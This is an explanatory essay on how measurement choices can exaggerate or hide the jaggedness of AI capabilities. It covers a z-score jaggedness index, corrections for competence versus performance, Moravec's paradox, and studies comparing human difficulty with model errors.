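# Measurement artifacts that exaggerate or hide the jaggedness of AI capabilities

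## What does it mean to call AI capabilities jagged?

Jaggedness is unevenness in an AI system's abilities across tasks, judged against a reference profile, usually a human one. For example, a system might match experts at something hard but fail at something most people find easy. Some of this unevenness may belong to the systems themselves, and some may come from the way people test them. The two are difficult to separate because both appear as a high score next to a low one.

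The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a recent example. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think, a Google DeepMind model, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. But in March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, which was right 50.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three hours.

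The two results come from models made by different companies, so the example describes the state of the art as a whole. Showing that a single system is jagged would require both scores from that system.

Elementary failures have also become harder to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who helped to coin the term "jagged frontier", wrote in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) that the jaggedness of Anthropic's newest model is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The gaps he describes are in taste and judgment. For example, the model wrote a 182-page research paper because it answered every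 criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

### Where the term comes from

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland et al., 2026), first posted as a working paper in September 2023. In its experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced better work. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond those abilities, the consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer.

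The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it hurts, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of it. The experiment is good evidence that both sides exist, but weaker evidence about how irregular the boundary is, since only one task lay outside it, by the researchers' design. The experiment also measured people working with a model rather than the model alone.

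Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, settled on the term "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. He wanted a word for the fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Three minutes later, Mollick pointed him to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange.

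Karpathy applied the idea to the AI itself rather than to people using AI, but he still measured AI against people. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes him saying that some things work very well "by human standards" while others fail catastrophically, "again by human standards". The Indian Express version of the story also includes his contrast with the human brain, where knowledge and problem-solving abilities correlate and improve together from birth to adulthood. That contrast explains why the pattern surprises people, since we can safely assume that a person who can do olympiad mathematics can also read a clock.

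Other writers use "jagged" for other comparisons. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error among prompts that look alike to the user. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) list five senses from the literature, including performance that falls as a model gets larger or as it reasons for longer. In their own study, they compare models with one another on open-ended idea generation, with no human baseline, and find that the models rank differently on general questions than on scientific ones. A system could be jagged in one of these senses and smooth in another. From here on, jaggedness means unevenness across tasks by human standards, as in Karpathy's remark.

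### Benchmarks, baselines and profiles

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. A score is a system's result under that rule, such as the percentage of questions it answers correctly. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same test. A capability profile is a side-by-side comparison of a system's measured levels on several different abilities or tasks.

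Raw benchmark scores give a poor profile of AI capabilities because benchmarks differ in difficulty and units. Stanford HAI handles this by expressing the best model's score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. The best model at reading clocks scores about 56%. The method is easy to follow, but it ignores how much people differ from one another. A score ten points below the human average is unremarkable on a test where people's scores vary widely, but very unusual on one where nearly everyone scores about the same.

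### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper of January 2026, propose a measure that takes human variation into account. For each task i, take the model's score x, subtract the human mean μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which is the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread around their mean:

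z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i, clipped so that it lies between −C and +C

A z of 1 puts the model one human standard deviation above the human average. Clipping means that any value beyond the limit C counts as C; Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as an example. They clip because models can be so far beyond people at some tasks that a single result would swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across the N tasks in the profile, where z̄ is their mean:

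J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄)² ]

They work through the calculation for two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a fifteen-question mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. They put the human mean at 6.24 and the standard deviation at 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. For these, they use a human mean of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8%.

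Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, so z = (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, so z = (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the two z-scores, so J = 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 on AIME and 75% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and J = 0.91.

On these figures, Gemini became smoother from one generation to the next, mostly because it caught up on the puzzles. It had little room to improve on AIME, where a perfect score gives a z of only 2.50. Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method, without endorsing the two benchmarks. They leave the estimation of J for actual models to future research, so 0.91 shouldn't be treated as a measurement of Gemini 3 Pro's jaggedness.

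J measures the shape of a profile, not its height. A system that scores two standard deviations below the human mean on every task has a mean z of −2, and because every task lies at that mean, its J is 0. A system two standard deviations above the human mean on every task also has a J of 0. A system can be better at some tasks than others and still count as smooth. Human populations have strengths and weaknesses too, and the formula subtracts the human mean task by task, so a system that shares them gets a flat profile.

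"Uniformly strong" here means having the same z on every test, which even perfect scores don't guarantee. A perfect score gives a z of only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.50 on AIME, so a model that made no mistakes on either test would still have a J of about 0.47. If it got everything wrong on both, its J would be about 0.52. These values arise because the human averages are at different distances from the top and bottom of the two tests' scales, not because the model's answers are uneven.

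### Where error can enter

The formula has five inputs that someone has to choose or measure: the tasks, the model's score, the human mean, the human spread and the clipping limit. An error or an arbitrary choice in any of them can raise or lower J. The table changes one input at a time in the example from Morris and colleagues. All figures except those in the first row are calculated from invented changes.

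| Change to the inputs | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (published inputs) | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Add a third task with z = +1 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Add a third task with z = −3 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score ten points higher | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score ten points lower | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| Human mean on AIME two points higher | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| Human mean on ARC-AGI-1 set to 100% | 2.29 | 1.69 |
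| Human spread on ARC-AGI-1 halved | 2.01 | 0.67 |
| Clipping limit lowered from 3 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The choice of tasks affects Gemini 3 Pro's J the most. One bad failure more than doubles it and makes the model look more jagged than its predecessor, if both models fail equally badly. There is no agreed list of tasks that would prevent this. Morris and colleagues consider profiles built from the ten to twenty broad abilities of cognitive psychology, from practical skills (one European catalogue lists about 14,000), and from the jobs that people actually give to AI systems. These profiles would produce different values of J for the same model. J also depends on why a test was written. Kelly and colleagues chose their seed prompts partly for "Shock Value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would be surprising. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it doesn't produce a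 random sample of easy tasks.

A model's score can be too low because the model could not make out the input or lacked a tool, and too high because the questions were in its training data. The effect on J depends on which score is wrong. Understating a weak result widens the gap between the model's strong and weak scores and raises J, while understating a strong result narrows that gap and lowers J.

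The human mean needs as much scrutiny as the model's score, since the formula subtracts one from the other. Sometimes nobody has measured it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes a chart of human and AI performance in which the human baselines for office tasks (for AI agents) and household tasks (for robots) are assumed to be 100% because people do such things routinely. But people make mistakes at routine tasks, as the human mean of 90.1% on clocks shows. Making the same assumption for ARC-AGI-1 raises J for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.50 to 2.29. Even measured means may come from very different groups of people (Morris and colleagues describe their mathematics baseline as an expert one), and J depends on which group is used.

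The human spread gets less attention than the mean, but changing it can move J in opposite directions for two models. Halving the spread on ARC-AGI-1 doubles each model's distance from the human average, measured in standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was below that average, so its puzzle score falls further and J rises to 2.01. Gemini 3 Pro was above it, so its puzzle score moves up towards its mathematics score and J falls to 0.67. Published comparisons often omit the spread. Stanford HAI, for example, gives a single human figure for clock-reading with no standard deviation, which isn't enough to compute a z-score. The omission matters because people vary least on the easy tasks that make jaggedness striking, and a small σ turns a modest shortfall into a very large z-score.

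At that point the clipping limit, C, applies. Clipping never increases J, since it can only pull values closer together, but J still depends on the choice of C. A high C lets one extreme task dominate, while a low C hides real extremes. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (z = 2.3) or the 99.9th (z = 3.1). In their example the limit of 3 changes nothing because no score reaches it, but the limit alone might determine the result for a task that almost everyone can do.

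A measurement artifact is a peak or gap produced by how a capability was measured rather than by the capability the score is supposed to show. This definition assumes that a test can misrepresent a system's strengths as well as its weaknesses. Errors in J are one kind of artifact, but artifacts also arise when someone compares two scores without computing anything.

Morris and colleagues note that people draw opposite safety conclusions from an uneven capability profile. Some worry that great skill in one domain without common sense could lead to accidents and misuse. Others think missing skills could keep a system dependent on human help and so make loss of control less likely. Either conclusion is unfounded if the apparent strength or weakness behind it is a measurement artifact.

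## When should a limitation be corrected for, and when does it count as a real gap?

A measurement artifact is possible only if a score can misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. Following a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965, cognitive scientists separate performance, the behaviour observed on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. For example, English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" usually know the past tense of "swim" and have just misspoken.

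Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urges researchers to distinguish performance from competence, as developmental psychologists do. Infants drop their toys, but they also stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they drop toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity.

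Correcting for a limitation can also confirm a real gap. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. His failure to learn syntax is better evidence of missing competence than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

### Making the comparison fair

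Firestone describes three ways to equalise conditions, all from research on image recognition. One is to give machines human limitations. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a neural network label it a dog, although people see no difference. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks when the image first passed through a model of the human retina. These changes made the cats look doglike to people too, at least when people saw the images briefly.

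Researchers can also give people the limitations of machines. Some networks confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, but they have to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Sometimes a fair test requires different materials for people and networks. People can recognise an object from a small patch of an image, but their accuracy collapses when the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy also collapsed when researchers selected the patches for networks. It had seemed to decline gradually when they used patches selected for people.

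After Firestone's checks, one gap remained, in judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on this task, and all performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the networks' feedforward design, in which signals travel only from input to output. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary for such tasks. Firestone had already described the solution in an early version of their work as inefficient. The evidence therefore supports slow learning better than it supports a fundamental inability.

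These results are about image classifiers from 2020 and earlier, so they support the method but tell us little about current models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a more recent example involving language models. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

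Lampinen's result undermines the claim that people handle nesting better than models when both know what the task is. It doesn't show how untrained people would compare with unprompted models. Finding that out would require testing people without training.

### Auxiliary demands

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it targets. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses arithmetic as an example. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder in a way that is part of arithmetic, while turning the same sums into word problems adds a demand that is separate from it. Removing that separate demand makes the test purer rather than more lenient.

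One of Hu and Frank's experiments tested whether models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", including 650 pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar. In the more demanding version, the prompt contained both sentences and asked which was more grammatically correct, "1" or "2". They ran this version with the sentences in both orders. In the less demanding version, they asked no question and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, counting the model as right if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability.

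The tests covered 13 open models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). All were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Comparing probabilities generally gave higher accuracy than asking the model, and the difference tended to be smaller for larger models.

The statistical evidence for that shrinkage is weak (p = 0.046), and two model families, Pythia and OLMo, didn't show it clearly. The evidence was stronger when models completed number patterns (p = 0.009) or predicted words (p = 0.005). On trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, Hu and Frank found no significant interaction between model size and test method.

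If weaker models lose more to auxiliary demands, a demanding test exaggerates the difference between small and large models. This pattern also suggests that frontier models need smaller corrections for these demands, but that extrapolates from models released by early 2024. The method also requires access to probabilities that many commercial developers don't provide. The broader problem remains current, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output constraints among the factors that can affect performance.

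### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf argue that evaluators who judge models by human standards make the mistake of assuming that failure on a test always means the competence is missing, which they call "auxiliary oversight". A competent model can also fail because of auxiliary demands, which are parts of the task unrelated to the competence being tested, or because it had too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built a model that refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers. In one example, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars, and the model has to fill in what was too big. After a few rounds of refinement it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

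The other mistake is "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a competence because the model's method isn't human. Millière and Rathkopf instead ask whether the method generalises. A model with a general algorithm for addition would be competent at it even if no person adds that way, while a model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not, since it couldn't handle new ones.

They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard "under ideal conditions". The definition doesn't specify which conditions count as ideal, and most disputes about corrections are about that question.

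### What it takes to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the familiar idea that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Since models may not literally try to do anything, Harding and Sharadin replace trying to do X with producing output that is best explained as directed at doing X. On their account, a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it produces such output. Background conditions include the prompt and most of the software around the model.

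One proposed way to test whether a model is really adding 23 and 34 is to change the input. Its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the + sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question gets the sum right but fails this test, because its answer doesn't depend on the numbers.

Suppose a model solves a visual puzzle only when someone describes the picture to it. Experiments with grid puzzles come close to this case. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a query, such as a pair of numbers to add, from the input that presents it to the model. If the query is the abstract pattern in the puzzle, a description is another way to present it, and the model has the ability. If the query is the picture itself, describing it is part of the task. A second model could supply the description, but they treat complex scaffolding as creating a new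 model, so the combination would have the ability.

The description might also contain some of the reasoning. Someone who writes "the third shape is the first one upside down" has already found the rule. An evaluator could check for this by putting a false hint in the description and seeing whether the model follows it.

Harding and Sharadin's evaluation protocol discards outputs that don't respond to relevant changes in the input, because they don't count as attempts. But a model that can't make out a pictured puzzle may well give the same answer after a crucial square changes colour, so the protocol would discard the failures in dispute. Harding and Sharadin do advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of queries, which would prevent an evaluator from crediting it with solving pictured puzzles based on the few that remain.

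*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability if its average performance across a range of queries and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and withstands minor changes. Suppose a model solves 90% of puzzles from descriptions and 10% from pictures. Its average is 50% on an even mix but 18% with nine pictures for every description, so whether it counts as having the capability depends on the mix. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. This distinction handles the case better, because the reasoning is latent and the ability to read the picture is absent unless some prompt brings it out.

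### The case against correcting

There is a good case for not correcting for the failure. People who give a model a picture usually want an answer about that picture. If the claim is about the whole task, such as reading a clock, then seeing is part of the task, and a model that can't read the clock face fails it even if it could tell the time from a description of the hands.

Corrections that only raise scores are also biased, even if each one is reasonable. Most of Firestone's examples turn an apparent difference between people and machines into a similarity. Chance alone can make such a difference look smaller if evaluators keep only the higher scores. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points. An evaluator who runs two equally good versions of the test and keeps the higher score will report about 53% on average. With ten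 versions, the average best score is nearly 58%. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, success in one favourable set of conditions establishes an ability, while denying it requires failure in every set, which encourages this kind of search. Evaluators who search only where a model did badly will make its profile smoother, whatever its real abilities are.

An evaluator can excuse any failure by treating whatever the model does badly as an auxiliary demand, separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat average people at analogies between strings of letters. When Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rearranged the alphabet, the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting, which models do badly without tools, so the failure wasn't evidence against analogical reasoning. But people also have to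 keep track of positions in the rearranged alphabet.

Millière and Rathkopf offer a limit, which is that a demand is auxiliary for a model if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. The criterion is reasonable, but applying it directly requires looking inside the model, which a benchmark score doesn't let us do. Hu and Frank admit that their own conception of a demand is informal.

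Even success under generous conditions may not establish that a system has the competence being tested. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which presents a framework for interpreting AI performance, treats good output as only part of the evidence for a competence because, it argues, very different systems can produce the same output.

### Do successes get the same treatment?

According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers use the distinction almost exclusively to question language models' successes. They have good reasons to question them. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three simple rules, such as saying yes when the sentences shared enough words, explained much of its success. Its performance fell on examples where the rules gave the wrong answer. Harding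 and Sharadin also cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset of causes and effects.

So the field as a whole does scrutinise both successes and failures, but a single comparison can mislead when it scrutinises only one of them. Giving a model better prompts on its weak tasks without checking its strong tasks for shortcuts makes it look more capable and less jagged than it is. Checking only the strong tasks makes it look less capable, and can also make it look less jagged by lowering its highest scores.

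People's scores need checking too. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to judge items from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral questions. On average, participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. This is further evidence against assuming that people would score perfectly, although some of the official answers are doubtful.

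### A rule for legitimate corrections

A workable rule is to state the claim being tested, then correct only for limitations outside it. The claim should specify the system and its tools, the form of the input, the tasks, and how reliably the system has to succeed. If the claim includes reading pictures, the score should include failures to read them. Stating the claim before seeing the results makes it harder to redefine the ability afterwards. The evaluator should also apply the same corrections to high and low scores.

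The claim also has to specify the comparison with people. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes making similar errors. Removing an obstacle that affects only machines might be fair when testing for human-level performance, but when testing for human-like performance it could remove evidence that machines make different errors from people.

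To test the claim that nobody could use a system to create malware, an evaluator should describe pictures, add tools, rewrite prompts and try many times, because a malicious user can do all of these. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't do so itself. They also suggest that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation could be cause for concern. Memorised answers should count in full, since working malware does the same damage whether the model recalled it or devised it. These choices bias the result upward, which is mostly appropriate because the claim is about the worst the system could do, but the evaluator shouldn't supply help that no attacker could get.

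An insurer deciding whether to rely on a system to assess photographs of damaged cars needs a different test. Reading photographs is part of the job, so the evaluator shouldn't provide descriptions of them. The system should have tools only if the insurer's version has them. It is worth correcting the score if the test marks answers wrong for breaking a format that the insurer doesn't use. One success in a hundred attempts doesn't help the insurer, and successes on memorised photographs don't count because the insurer will have new ones.

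Claims about general intelligence are harder to test because people mean different things by them. If the claim is only that a system can reason about abstract patterns, describing the picture in words and discarding memorised answers are both legitimate corrections. If the claim also covers perception, a failure to read the picture still counts, but as a gap in perception rather than reasoning.

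Scoring a limitation separately from the ability it obscures can make a profile more jagged. Suppose a model has a z-score of 2 in mathematics and −1 on pictured puzzles, which gives a jaggedness index of 1.50. Further testing replaces the puzzle score with a 1 for reasoning from descriptions and a −2 for reading pictures. The index rises to 1.70 because the picture-reading score is further below the model's other scores than the original puzzle score was.

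## Is the unevenness only a mismatch with what humans find hard?

A model may still do very well on one task and badly on another after an evaluator makes every legitimate correction. Its performance might look uneven only because people are the standard of comparison.

A version of this suspicion is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

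Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had a very long time to refine the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing the effort. He called people "prodigious olympians" in these areas. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so we are still bad at it, and he suspected it seems difficult only because we are the ones doing it. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, made the related point in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

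AI's progress since 1988 does not fit this explanation well. Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that AI has steadily caught up with people on skills that our ancestors' environment rewarded, including recognising faces, producing language and understanding other people's minds. If old skills were reliably the hard ones for AI, it should have taken longer to catch up on these.

### The deflationary argument

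Even if Moravec was wrong about evolution, his observation suggests that jaggedness may come entirely from judging AI by what humans find difficult. We call tasks easy or hard according to how much effort they take people, which depends on how human brains work. A system with different hardware and a different history will have its own ranking of tasks by difficulty, and there is no reason to expect it to match ours. If we list its results in our order, they will look jagged.

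Humans would look uneven too if tasks were ranked by how hard machines find them. People recognise a friend across the street in an instant, but Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that AI systems can quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read. Under that ranking, people would be failing an easy task when they couldn't search a long document in a few seconds.

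The online essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* supposes that the computational difficulty of each kind of problem covers many orders of magnitude, while the range from "easy" to "very difficult" for people usually covers one or less. On a logarithmic scale from 0 to 10, people might find object recognition easy at 8 and difficult at 9, and symbol manipulation easy at 0.5 (three items) and very difficult at 1.5 (thirty items).

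A machine that scored 5 on both scales would seem hopeless at recognising objects and superhuman at handling symbols. The numbers are guesses, and calling this machine "even" assumes that a 5 represents the same level of ability on both scales. Still, the example shows how a narrow human range could make a modest difference look dramatic.

### Which tasks get attention

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a different objection, that nobody has tested the paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that it describes what AI researchers find worth working on. A proper test would sample from all tasks and record how hard each one is for people and for AI. The examples in this table are his, but the counts are invented.

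| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe (400 tasks) | Playing soccer (100 tasks) |
| Hard for people | Searching the web (100 tasks) | Identifying hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts (400 tasks) |

Researchers care about soccer because people show that it can be done, and about web search because it makes people more productive. Tasks like tic-tac-toe get little discussion because programmers solve them every day, and predicting hit songs gets little because hardly anyone makes progress on it.

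With the invented counts, the correlation between being easy for people and being easy for AI is +0.6 across all 1,000 tasks. For someone who looks only at soccer-like and search-like tasks, it is −1. If they also look at one in ten of the other tasks, it is still −0.43. So a strong paradox can appear even when human difficulty is a good guide to AI difficulty.

Narayanan's critique is a sound objection to the paradox as a general law, and it also explains why the paradox predicts badly. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for AI until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. But he doesn't count the tasks in each cell either, so the true correlation remains unknown. And adding the other 800 tasks, which either everyone or nobody can do, only reduces the share of tasks on which people and AI differ. All 200 of those tasks remain.

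### Reversals survive a change of scale

The deflationary argument's strongest point is that the size of a gap depends on the scale. Suppose the median person scores 40 on both a mathematics test and a vocabulary test, while a model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in vocabulary. The model leads by 50 points in mathematics and 20 in vocabulary. If we stretch the vocabulary scale so that 60 becomes 90 and 40 stays at 40, both leads are 50 points and the profile is flat. The model has not changed, and everyone keeps the same rank on the new scale.

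But this doesn't work when the model beats a group on one task and loses to the same group on another. Here are some invented scores for five people and a model:

| Test | Five people | Model | People the model beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 | 90 | 5 |
| Reading clocks | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 50 | 0 |

On clocks, the model is 40 points behind the median person. Replacing each clock score x with 10√x reduces the gap to about 24 points, and replacing it with x²/100 increases it to 56. Other formulas that preserve the order of the scores could make the gap as small as we like, but they can't eliminate it, because the lower score stays lower. On any such scale, the model beats all five people at mathematics and none of them at clocks.

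This argument can fail if it relies on the human mean, because rescaling the scores can move a model from below the mean to above it. Suppose three people score 1, 1 and 100, and a model scores 25. The people's mean is 34, so the model is below average. If we take square roots, the people score 1, 1 and 10, with a mean of 4, and the model scores 5. The model is now above average, although the ranking is the same. It is therefore safer to define a reversal by medians or by the share of people the model beats. The comparison group also has to be the same for both tests, since losing to experts on one test and beating amateurs on the other is not a reversal.

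A genuine reversal shows that the model and the group have different profiles, a difference that no choice of scale can remove. It doesn't show that the model is the unusual one, because people's abilities are just as uneven when measured against the model's. People also show reversals when compared with one another, as a violinist and a chess player would. Coey grants this but worries that AI may be jagged in an "alien way" that human institutions can't handle. Supporting that worry requires evidence about how much the tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people.

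### Does human difficulty predict AI errors within a domain?

If AI had a completely separate ranking of difficulty, knowing what people find hard would not help us predict where it fails. This could be true within a domain, such as between easy and hard anagrams, or across domains, such as between anagrams and science questions that people find equally hard. It can be true in one case but not the other, and most of the evidence is about difficulty within a domain.

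Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues ran an early test in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, questions on addition, anagrams, city geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They put each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They measured difficulty using features such as the number of letters in an anagram, which they converted into the percentage of people expected to fail.

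Accuracy fell as questions got harder for humans, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. Yet the models made mistakes even on very easy questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

These results are compatible. A model whose accuracy falls steadily from 80% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest is very predictable, but there is no level at which a user can stop checking its answers. A safe region would require the model to get nearly everything right up to some level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found one region close to that, in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Since they put all five domains on one scale of expected human failure, GPT-4's errors on easy anagrams are also evidence of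 disagreement between human and model difficulty across domains.

The study has limits even as a record of past models. Its difficulty scores reflect the expectations of participants who were mostly non-experts, and it excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. The leading models' near-perfect scores on *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that errors on easy questions are now much rarer.

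The general relationship has lasted, though. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested models on 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. The answer to one puzzle is *advocaat*, which is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog and the surname of a football coach. Three native speakers tried each puzzle, and together they got 54% right. This table shows the accuracy of two OpenAI models, the second at its highest reasoning setting.

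| People who solved the puzzle | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Measured in odds (right answers per wrong answer), the relationship between human difficulty and model performance is barely weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's odds are about 8.2 times as high on the puzzles that everyone solved as on those that nobody solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol's are about 7.7 times as high. In percentage points, the gap between these groups shrinks by about half, from 47.5 to 22.8, but that is partly because GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the maximum score. The 7.7 figure is rough, because GPT-5.6 Sol's errors on the easiest 57 puzzles amount to fewer than three puzzles.

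Models and people may agree on what is hard partly because models learn from human writing. van Noord and Voors found that answers common in Dutch news text were easier for both. Many things that are unfamiliar to people will also be rare in the text a model is trained on, so the model is less different from us than the deflationary argument assumes.

Evidence from grammar supports the same conclusion. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), the difficulty ranking of seven sentence structures was closer to the human ranking for larger open models than for smaller ones. The main exception was garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", which first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. These were harder for the models than the other structures.

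Some other exceptions are severe. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists spelling-puzzle words that most people found but models almost always missed. People found "loll" 83.4% of the time and "illicit" 84.3%, while the models missed each word 98.3% of the time. The models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the two kinds of agreement were measured in different units. Both words have doubled consonants, so the cause may be specific to how models process spelling.

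*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, reports no reliable relationship between how much human graders disagreed on a question and how badly the AI graded it. This evidence is limited because the estimated effect, though near zero, is very uncertain, and graders may disagree because the marking scheme is vague rather than because the question is hard.

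How long a task takes people is another measure of how hard they find it. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled people on software tasks and calculates a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of these tasks and 26 AI models. Human time was a good guide to how hard a task was for AI overall, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

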